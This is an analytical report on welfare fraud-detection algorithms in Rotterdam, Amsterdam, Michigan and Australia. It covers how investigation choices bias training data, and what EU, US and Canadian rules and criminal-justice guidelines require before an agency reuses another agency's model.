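Systems for finding benefit fraud or overpayments failed badly in Rotterdam, Amsterdam, Michigan and Australia. None of these systems moved to another agency, so they provide no direct evidence about transfer. But they show that a guarantee from validation can fail even without a move. They also show how an agency, by choosing and judging cases, creates the outcome data that it later uses to train and test a model. A second agency that borrows the model inherits the effects of those choices and judgments.

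### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and regularly calls some of them in to check that their payments are still correct. In 2017 it began using a model from the consulting firm Accenture to help choose whom to call in. The model turned 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1, and the city selected about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam took over development in 2018, fitted a new version every year, and stopped using the model around the end of 2021.

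The training data covered 12,707 people whom Rotterdam had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients in a random sample. The gap arose because the city also acted on anonymous tips and carried out themed checks, such as checking every man in one postcode. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation with WIRED, reports that the city trained the model on cases from all these sources but declined to detail how it had selected them.

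"Broken a rule" did not necessarily mean fraud. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to councillors, the city's executive insists that these checks are not fraud investigations and mostly find errors to correct. The city may have seen them that way, but one mother described investigators counting toothbrushes and going through her laundry. Either way, another agency couldn't have read the score as a probability of fraud, because the model had not been trained to distinguish fraud from a mistake on a form.

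Rotterdam's model had at least been tested, unlike the fraud scorecard that other Dutch municipalities shared. According to the city's internal documents, it performed 50% better than picking people at random. The value of that result depends on which cases the city used. If it compared the model with its random sample, 1,000 checks would find about 315 violations instead of 210. If it used held-out training cases, half of which were violations, then 75% of the cases the model selected were violations, but that group did not resemble the city's benefit recipients.

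Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the model's accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the first reading is right, although even then about 685 of the 1,000 people would have come in for nothing. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *gekleurde technologie* that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older ways of working.

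### Whom the model suspected

The journalists obtained the model, along with its training data, which Rotterdam had accidentally disclosed in the code of a web page. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, they counted anyone in the top 10% of scores as flagged and ran two kinds of test. In one, they compared real groups, such as parents and non-parents. In the other, they compared copies of the whole dataset that differed in only one respect, such as a copy in which everyone was a woman and another in which everyone was a man.

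| Comparison | Type of test | How much more often the model flags the first group |
|---|---|---|
| People in financial difficulty and others | Real groups | More than 2 times |
| People who had not passed the Dutch requirement and those who had | Real groups | Almost 2 times |
| Poor and good Dutch, across all the language inputs | Altered copies | 2.2 times |
| Women and men | Altered copies | 1.25 times |
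| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | Altered copies | More than 5 times |

The two kinds of test can produce quite different results. Parents made up 1.7 times as large a share of the flagged group as of the training data. When the journalists set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that tend to go with being a parent.

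Age affected the model's scores more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says that the algorithm didn't process age. An official elsewhere who relied on the register would have been wrong about the model's most important input.

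These tests show whom the model flagged but not whether the flags were correct, because Rotterdam refused to release the outcomes of its investigations. If young people with poor Dutch had more overpayments, an accurate model would also flag more of them. Even the outcomes wouldn't have settled whether the flags were correct, because they depended on whom the city had chosen to investigate.

### How investigations shape the records

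Suppose an agency has two groups of 1,000 recipients, and 10% of each group are overpaid. Staff investigate a random half of the first group and a random tenth of the second, and they find every overpayment among the people they investigate.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 500 | 100 |
| Overpayments found | 50 | 10 |
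| Recorded rate if everyone else counts as clean | 5% | 1% |
| Recorded rate among people investigated | 10% | 10% |

If the agency treats everyone it didn't investigate as correctly paid, the first group appears five times as risky as the second, entirely because of the agency's own choices.

A held-out test on these records would not reveal the mistake. A model that flagged everyone in the first group and nobody in the second would be useless, with a true recall of 50% and a true AUC of 0.5. Measured against the records, however, it would catch 50 of the 60 known overpayments, a recall of 83%, and its AUC would be 0.67, which people who validate court risk scores would call moderate.

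The mistake can also repeat from year to year. Suppose the agency divides next year's 600 investigations in proportion to the recorded rates. The first group again gets 500 and the second gets 100, and the new records again show 5% and 1%. After ten years, such consistent data would look like strong evidence that the first group is riskier. If the agency instead uses all 600 investigations on the group that appears riskier, the records will show 6% and 0%.

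The problem in this example is easy to fix by leaving out everyone staff did not investigate. The rate is then 10% in both groups.

### Cases chosen for reasons outside the file

Leaving those people out works only because staff picked at random within each group. Now suppose they investigate 100 people in each group. In the first group, they still pick at random and find 10 overpayments. In the second, they follow up 100 tips from neighbours and find 40. The groups are as alike as before, but the overpayment rates among the investigated cases are 10% and 40%.

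If nobody records the tips in the file, a model can only attribute the difference to whatever distinguishes the two groups, such as sex or neighbourhood. It will give everyone in the second group a risk of 40%. If the agency then uses the model to pick 100 people from that whole group without using tips, it will find about 10 overpayments, or only 6 or 7 if it picks from those nobody had reported. Testing the model on more cases that began with tips would again confirm the 40%.

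In symbols, let $S=1$ mean that staff investigated a case. The true risk for people with file *X* is

$$P(Y \mid X)=P(S{=}1 \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X,S{=}1)+P(S{=}0 \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X,S{=}0)$$

The agency never observes the last factor, the risk among people it did not investigate. Counting them as not overpaid sets that factor to zero. Using only investigated cases sets it equal to $P(Y \mid X,S{=}1)$, which is correct if, among people with identical files, the choice of whom to investigate is unrelated to who is overpaid. That condition fails when the agency chooses cases using tips, or caseworkers' hunches that have some predictive value.

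Without such an assumption, the records leave the true overpayment rate largely unknown. In the second group, staff found 40 overpayments and left 900 people unexamined, so the rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. More tips of the same kind would narrow this range only slowly, as staff examined more of the 900. A modest random sample of the 900 would narrow it much faster.

Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had investigated, so it risked this second kind of bias. Some ways of choosing whom to investigate were more troublesome than others. A check on every man in one postcode selects people by facts in the file, so a model that has those facts as inputs can in principle allow for it. The same is true of people the model itself picked in earlier years, provided the later version uses the same inputs. Tips are harder to allow for because they may depend on facts that aren't in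 the file. Nobody outside the city knows how many of the 12,707 cases began with a tip, or whom the tips were about, so the journalists could show that this bias was likely but not how large it was.

Tips cause harm when they exaggerate the risk of some groups more than others. The high share of violations in the training data wasn't necessarily the main problem, because Rotterdam took the people at the top of a ranked list, and the same people would have been at the top if the scores had exaggerated everyone's odds equally.

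*Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, a Gemeente.nu article for local officials, suggests that Rotterdam should have used data on all recipients instead of only those it had re-examined. If the city had done that by treating the others as compliant, it would have replaced the second bias with the first. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) give better advice in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*. They recommend combining risk profiles with random samples and experts' choices to break feedback loops. The agency would also need to label the random cases in the data so that it could test the model on them alone.

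Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) criticises governments for training models on "convenience samples" of existing administrative data. But it also lists random samples among the mistaken fixes, and calls on states to ban risk profiling in social security. A random sample solves the problem of who gets investigated, but it doesn't remove the judgement of the person who reviews each case. If staff are quicker to record a violation for people with poor Dutch, they will do so in a random sample as well.

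### If another city had copied Rotterdam

When the model was launched, Accenture praised its "sophisticated data-driven approach" as an example to other cities. A city that copied the fitted model would also have copied weights that partly reflected who gets reported to the authorities in Rotterdam. Even if the city's benefit recipients were identical to Rotterdam's, the reports made about them would follow a different pattern, so the scores would fit its records badly. To an outside observer, this would look like the conditional shift that census experiments found between US states.

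Many of the inputs would also have been hard to reproduce. Fifty-four of them came from caseworkers' opinions. The model recorded only whether a comment field was filled in, so "shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect. About half of the people had a language code of 0, and the city couldn't say what the 0 meant. Retraining on local data would have replaced Rotterdam's tips with the new city's tips.

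Rotterdam's practice of checking some recipients at random is worth copying. These checks produced the 21% figure, the only number in this case that describes recipients in general. The city could have used the same cases to measure the model's accuracy and compare its errors between groups. Instead, it tried to develop a fairer model and gave up because it couldn't rule out that some inputs were proxies for origin.

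### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam knew about many of these problems when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The system screened new welfare applications and flagged some as "investigation-worthy". It used 15 inputs, none of them sex, age or nationality, and a type of model whose scores staff could break down and explain. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which covers an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

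The training data was again past investigations, about 3,400 in total. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that its staff had some room for interpretation when they assigned the label.

Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, before anyone's benefit depended on it. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which Rotterdam's auditors found that Rotterdam had not done.

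As its measure of fairness, the city chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. An agency can calculate this share by checking only the flagged cases, which isn't true of the false-positive rate. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
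| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the hit rate, because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong. On the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

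### The correction and the pilot

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by changing how much each training case counted. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the others, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, and the shares of people wrongly flagged in the two groups became almost equal. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

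As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in hit rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not looked at. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable if the groups have different base rates.

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than the old process would have, and its flags were justified about as often. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

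The model flagged too many people because it had learned from cases that were mostly worth investigating. Its scores were therefore too high for ordinary applications, but the city flagged everybody who scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this. Rotterdam's ranked list would not have had this problem, since the number of people taken from the top of a list is fixed.

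The reversal between groups is harder to explain, and a lower base rate alone probably didn't cause it. The figures for the original model imply that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in that test were worth investigating. To wrongly flag equal shares of both groups among such applicants, the city would have had to accept a false-positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. If the same rates had applied to ordinary applicants, few of whom in either group needed investigating, the model would still have wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch people more often.

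Chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 17% of the women and 14% of the men (a relative gap of about 22%), the margin of error on that 3-point difference would be about 3.5 points. The applicants or the reviewers may also have changed since 2022. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had, which is at least suggestive because staff decided which flags were wrong in both cases.

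Accounts of the pilot differ on how well the city could have investigated this. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed every application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says in its methodology that the model fully replaced the old screening, so no comparison was possible. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which was reasonable given the small numbers. But he also conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and a longer test would have been run on real applicants.

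Stopping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's process fair, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose errors the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described this as "a bit like no decision".

Smart Check's correction was tuned to one set of old cases, and it didn't hold for Amsterdam's own applicants a year or so later. There was even less reason to expect it to hold in a second city with other nationalities, other reviewers and a different share of faulty applications. Such a city might have found Smart Check attractive because Amsterdam had tested it more carefully than most agencies test their systems, but the city would have needed to recalculate the weights and run another live test.

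Such a city could easily have missed the bad news. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use. But it still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff. Both claims are based on the tests before the pilot.

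### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The system searched people's records for discrepancies, as *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, a Michigan Court of Appeals decision, describes it. It did not estimate anyone's risk. For almost two years the agency also let it automatically classify discrepancies as fraud. Penalties could reach four times the amount in question, and the state collected them by seizing wages and tax refunds.

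The agency ended automatic decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed its old cases:

| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided entirely by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Identified by computer, with some staff involvement (progress by May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final total for people who had not appealed (August 2017) | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

The first figure comes from a state review that the Associated Press (2017) reported, the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from the public broadcaster WKAR (2017). The state said it was refunding $20.8 million, and it dropped criminal charges against 186 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024)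 reports that a separate class action ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

In 72% of the reversals in the second row, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for seven weeks, loses the job, and claims benefit for the remaining six weeks of the quarter. The employer correctly reports $9,100 for the quarter, and the claimant correctly reports no earnings while on benefit. Spread over 13 weeks, $9,100 is $700 a week, so the calculation wrongly shows $700 of unreported income in each of the six weeks on benefit.

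Averaging may not have been the only fault. Government Technology reported signs of trouble in transferring data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Officials would neither confirm nor deny the trouble. Even a real discrepancy doesn't show fraud, since a person can get a figure wrong unintentionally.

The usual test of a predictive model could easily have missed all this, because the outcome recorded at Michigan's agency was largely the system's own finding. Suppose MiDAS makes 1,000 findings and 930 are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly accused people appeals and wins, the agency will record 93 mistakes and 907 correct findings, a hit rate of about 91% when the true rate is 7%. The agency counts people who didn't appeal as guilty, which is the reverse of the selective-labels problem, where people nobody investigated are counted as innocent.

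To detect the error, someone has to compare the findings with evidence from outside the calculation, such as weekly payslips. Holding back some of the files for testing wouldn't reveal it.

A human check like the one Michigan later added might not have protected another state that copied MiDAS. Findings were reversed much less often when staff were involved, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the reviewed findings were wrong. An employee who sees only the averaged wage cannot tell that the person was out of work that week.

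### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia made the same inference on a larger scale. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the government compared the yearly income that employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income that people declared to the benefits agency. Where the two didn't match and the person didn't supply an explanation, it divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then went on benefit would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. The recipient had to disprove the resulting debt, often with payslips several years old.

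In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. It later agreed to refund about A$721 million. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Those findings don't yield an error rate like Michigan's. Some people did owe money, and an average will sometimes come close to the right amount. But the law set entitlement by what a person earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. Even if a test had shown that averaged debts were usually about right, the government would still have lacked proof of any particular debt.

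An agency considering copying such a rule would need to check what period its own benefit depends on. If entitlement depends on income over a whole year, the agency can use the yearly total without averaging. If it depends on weekly or fortnightly income, averaging is harmless only for people whose pay never changes. Most people who claim unemployment benefit have just lost a job, so an unemployment agency's caseload is about the worst possible one for averaging. A low error rate among people with steady part-time work would give that agency no reason to expect a low rate among its own claimants.

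## What official rules require when a system is reused

An agency that borrows a model from another agency may have a legal duty to test it, depending on where the borrowing agency is. EU law will mostly let the agency rely on the supplier's test. US federal agencies must test a model before use, but they also have orders to reuse each other's assessments. American prison and probation services have used risk scores for decades, and their guidelines call for a new test in each place the scores are used.

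### Who has to test under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most duties on a system's provider, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system. Agency A built a model for itself, so it is both provider and deployer. If Agency B takes over the finished model, it is normally only a deployer.

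The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is less clear whether the list covers a score that only selects cases for review. The Act exempts some tools that do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as a fraud score does. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

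The provider of a high-risk system must test its accuracy and state the result in the instructions for use. The provider's data must also take account of the geographical and functional setting where it intends the system to run. This comes close to a rule about transfer, but the provider decides how broadly to describe the setting. A provider that sells a tool for "municipal welfare" needs data suited to municipal welfare in general, and the Act doesn't specify how many municipalities the data must cover. For benefit systems, the provider judges its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

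Agency B, as deployer, must follow the instructions, have trained staff oversee the system, monitor how it runs and report problems. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act does not explicitly require it to measure the hit rate on its own cases before it starts using the system. An agency can therefore rely on someone else's accuracy test, provided it keeps to the purpose the provider described.

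### When a copy counts as a new system

Under Article 25, an agency becomes a provider itself and takes on the duty to test if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk before. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose.

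Retraining Agency A's design on Agency B's cases would probably qualify, unless the provider had planned for local retraining. Writing a prompt that tells a chatbot to pick out suspicious benefit files would probably qualify too, because it gives a general-purpose product a high-risk use. Copying the fitted model unchanged probably would not qualify. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", but only as the provider specified them. If the provider's documents cover all municipalities, moving the model from a rich municipality to a poor one changes nothing legally.

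A recent amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing and validation. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Only an agency that becomes a provider has these rights to information and access. An agency that copies a model unchanged depends most heavily on the original test, but this article gives it no right to examine the system.

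### Earlier assessments "in similar cases"

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. *Article 27*, published online by the European Commission, requires the assessment to cover how and how often the agency will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, who oversees it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The agency "may, in similar cases, rely on previously conducted fundamental rights impact assessments" or on the provider's, but it must update anything that is out of date.

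Article 27 doesn't define "similar" or specify whose earlier assessments count, although the wording seems broad enough to include another agency's. The items it lists suggest that the two agencies should have similar procedures and affect similar people, and they don't include an accuracy figure.

If the agencies differ only in the share of recipients who are overpaid, as in the label-shift example, Agency B could copy Agency A's assessment almost word for word. Yet its staff would review seven people who weren't overpaid for every one who was, compared with 1.3 at Agency A. A regulator could reasonably insist that cases with such different error rates aren't similar, since the harm to recipients depends on those rates.

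Sometimes there is nothing to copy. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Rotterdam's old welfare model as a high-risk AI system but leaves the field for an impact assessment blank. (The city stopped using the model before the Act existed, so this wasn't a breach.)

An agency may be unable to share the data behind a fairness test. Since July 2026, agencies may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias. Agency A can therefore share its summary results for each ethnic group, but not the records that Agency B would need to reweight those results to its own caseload.

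### Postponed dates and older systems

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes "access to essential services" among the Annex III uses, so the duties apply to benefit systems from the earlier date. The Article 27 assessment also applies from that date.

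The Act will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding by itself, extends this grace period to later units of the same type and model, based on when the first unit came into use.

Suppose Agency A starts using a model in November 2027 and Agency B installs a copy in 2029. If the copy counts as another unit of the same model, Agency B needs no new certification before August 2030, even if nobody has tested the model on Agency B's recipients. But if Agency B retrained the model on local cases, that could count as a significant design change and make the full duties apply immediately. Until August 2030, the law could therefore discourage local retraining, which recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in Tennessee.

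### Two instructions to US federal agencies

The main rules for US federal agencies come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), gives agencies two instructions that are hard to combine.

The first requirement is that agencies offer each other the AI code they have developed or commissioned, including model weights, unless the law, a contract or a security risk prevents it. Agencies "must also reuse" existing resources, including "assessments of AI performance".

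Second, an agency must test high-impact AI before deploying it, and the tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model can send it queries and study the answers, or give the supplier evaluation data and get the results back.

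Vought does not state that the test must use the agency's own cases, so Agency B might argue that Agency A's assessment is enough. But the memorandum's definition of a "significant modification" includes a significant change in the context of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading, and agencies have to set requirements for reassessing a system after such a change. They should also streamline approvals for uses that are closely related in context and have substantially similar risks. Together, these provisions let Agency B rely on the old test unless it is misleading about the new use.

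That is a better criterion than the EU's, because it depends on the evidence rather than on how a supplier worded its documents. But Agency B can't tell whether a hit rate of 43.75% is misleading until it checks some of its own cases.

The memorandum keeps responsibility with the agency that uses the model. Someone inside that agency who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor for changes in the context or the data.

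An agency can avoid the test in several ways. Small, short pilots are largely exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency can also argue that the system's output isn't a principal basis for its decisions. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office has taken a similar position on hiring. It thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the stricter category, although pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to belong there. A benefit agency could try the same argument for a score that only sends a case to a reviewer.

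The personnel office's memo also indicates that the category was still in use in August 2026. The approach has outlasted a change of president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump memoranda to the same decade of advocacy. Both set minimum practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI, but neither covers state agencies, such as those that ran the failed unemployment systems in Michigan and California.

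### Canada's questionnaire and the NIST framework

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before an automated decision system goes into production, and to update it on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. After a significant modification, departments need a new and updated assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive remains current, since the Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to read it before they adopt AI.

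The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It scores a system on factors such as its design, the type of decision and the data. Two departments could run the same model for similar decisions and get the same score, even if the model had a much lower hit rate in one of them.

Departments must also check their data for bias before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that if the questionnaire puts a system at impact level 2 or higher, they must publish a peer review or a summary of one before the system goes into production. An outside reviewer is probably the most likely person to ask whether anyone has tested a borrowed model locally.

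The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses transfer more directly in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. In one measure, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. In another, it asks them to measure performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. An agency could meet the documentation part by recording that nobody has tested the model on a particular group, such as pensioners, and still use the model on that group.

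### Recurring tests in criminal justice

American states have regulated risk tools for prisons, probation and parole for much longer than they have regulated AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) found that most state laws on these tools require them to be validated, but few address revalidation. At least nine states require a review yearly or at another regular interval. A law that requires only a "validated" tool may allow an agency to argue that a test in another state is enough.

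The CSG Justice Center, part of an organisation that serves state governments, is much stricter in its guidelines for tools used after conviction. It holds that a tool's results may be valid in one place and not in another, because record-keeping, staff training, penal codes and reoffending rates all vary. It therefore says each agency should validate the tool locally, ideally before starting to use it. The agency can score old files and check what those people went on to do, or run a pilot and follow the participants. The Center says the test should be repeated at least every five years, and sooner after a major change in policy or population.

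The guidelines also set minimum standards. Staff who score the same person should agree at least 80% of the time, reoffending should rise with each risk level, and the AUC should be at least 0.65. By the AUC standard, Tennessee could have used Washington State's original models for men (0.69 on average) but not those for women (0.64).

None of the pass marks covers calibration. OxRec's AUC of 0.71 in England would have counted as "excellent", although its predictions there were about 20 percentage points too low. The CSG Justice Center suggests that a sample of 500 people would likely be large enough. That may be reasonable for reoffending, but at a benefit agency where 2% of recipients are overpaid, a random sample of 500 would include only about ten overpaid recipients.

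The rules ask for quite different kinds of evidence:

| Who the rules are for | May they rely on another body's test? | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU benefit agencies | Yes, within the purpose the provider described | Documents, then monitoring | From December 2027 |
| US federal agencies | In part, unless the new context makes it misleading | A test before use, not expressly on local cases, then monitoring | In force |
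| Canadian federal departments | Each system needs its own impact assessment | A questionnaire, data checks and sometimes peer review | In force |
| Organisations that follow NIST | Yes, if they document its limits | A test in similar conditions | Voluntary |
| At least nine US states | Not indefinitely | A recurring review | In force |
| Agencies that follow the criminal-justice guidelines | No | A local test, repeated at least every five years | Voluntary |

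### The argument over mutual recognition

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's compliance check doesn't have to be repeated in each member state. This is similar to mutual recognition in EU trade law, where countries generally accept goods that are lawfully on sale in another member state. Agencies could go further and accept each other's accuracy results.

The main argument for relying on earlier validation is that local testing takes so much staff time. At three hours a file, checking a random sample of 400 recipients would have taken Nissewaard 1,200 hours, ten times the hours it spent each year on the cases its model selected. If each of the 158 municipalities that used the fraud scorecard had done the same, they would have checked 63,200 recipients, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

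The CSG Justice Center also accepts that some small agencies lack the expertise to run a validation study that would pass outside review, and advises them to work with a university. If the law required a full local validation from every agency, some would probably do it badly or ignore the rule. Even one good shared test would have been an improvement for the Dutch scorecard.

The argument against recognition is that a hit rate depends on the caseload as well as the model. A kettle that is safe in Belgium is safe in Portugal, but nearly half of the moves between US states in the census experiments lowered a model's accuracy by more than five points. Recognition would also give suppliers a reason to test wherever their product does best, and each agency a reason to wait for another to pay for the test. Any mistake in the shared test would affect every agency that relied on it.

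Validation costs enough that agencies shouldn't each have to repeat all of it. Some findings don't depend on the caseload, such as whether the program gives the same result twice for the same input. TNO found that Nissewaard's program didn't, and other municipalities using the same program could have acted on that finding without running their own study. Agencies that share rules and reviewers could also test accuracy together, as the four municipalities served by Werk en Inkomen Lekstroom might. They would still need to draw cases from all four, because a good average could hide one town where most of the flags were wrong.

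## Criteria for revalidating a reused model

Agency B still has only its count of 1,120 flags, which is consistent with a hit rate of 43.75% (under covariate shift) or 12.5% (under label shift). Reviewing some of its own cases would show which is right, but reviews take staff time. In an afternoon, an official with both agencies' rule books can find some of the differences that would rule out reusing the model. The agency should therefore do the quick checks first and send investigators out only if the model passes them.

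Medicine has the most detailed guidance. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because the patients, the care and the record-keeping differ so much. The paper is a two-page opinion piece without new data, but the results from Tennessee and the US census are consistent with its recommendation.

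The test on past records, the silent run, the live pilot, the repeated checks and the sample-size formulas all come from this literature. It gives less guidance on cases the model doesn't flag. Many illnesses eventually become apparent, so a hospital often learns whom its model missed, but an overpayment may stay hidden until someone looks for it. The random sample of unflagged cases therefore comes from welfare practice. DWP already reviews such a sample, and Dutch researchers have recommended doing so.

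The pass marks, the stopping counts and the rules for deciding whether to recalibrate, retrain or reject a model are a synthesis of evidence from courts, prisons, hospitals and benefit agencies. No official body has endorsed them, and the sequence as a whole is untested.

### Setting the pass mark first

An agency that waits for the result before deciding what counts as good enough can talk itself into accepting almost anything. It should set a minimum hit rate in advance. If finding an overpayment is worth 1 and a needless review costs *w*, reviewing a flagged case gains *h* − (1 − *h*)*w* on average, where *h* is the hit rate. That is positive when

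$$h>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

With *w* = 0.3, the break-even hit rate is about 23%. Agency B passes easily under covariate shift and fails under label shift.

Medical statisticians use the same trade-off to calculate a model's net benefit, as *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) explains. A doctor picks the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good, and that choice determines how much a needless treatment counts against a useful one.

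The value of *w* should include the burden on the person under review as well as staff time. If a flag leads to a home visit and the agency sets *w* at 1, the break-even rate is 50% and the model fails even at Agency A.

The whole sequence looks like this:

| Stage | Guarantee tested | Pass condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on paper | The old result answers Agency B's question | Same purpose, same rule for what counts as an overpayment, same meaning for each important field | Retrain if a rule or field differs; reject if the purpose does |
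| Silent run | The model works on local records | Nearly every case gets a score, repeat runs agree, and staff can handle the number of flags | Repair the data feed, retrain without the field, or leave out cases the model can't score |
| Blind random sample | Hit rate, and a rough limit on missed cases | Hit rate clearly above break-even and above the rate in unflagged cases | Recalibrate or reset the threshold if higher scores still mean more overpayments; otherwise retrain or reject |
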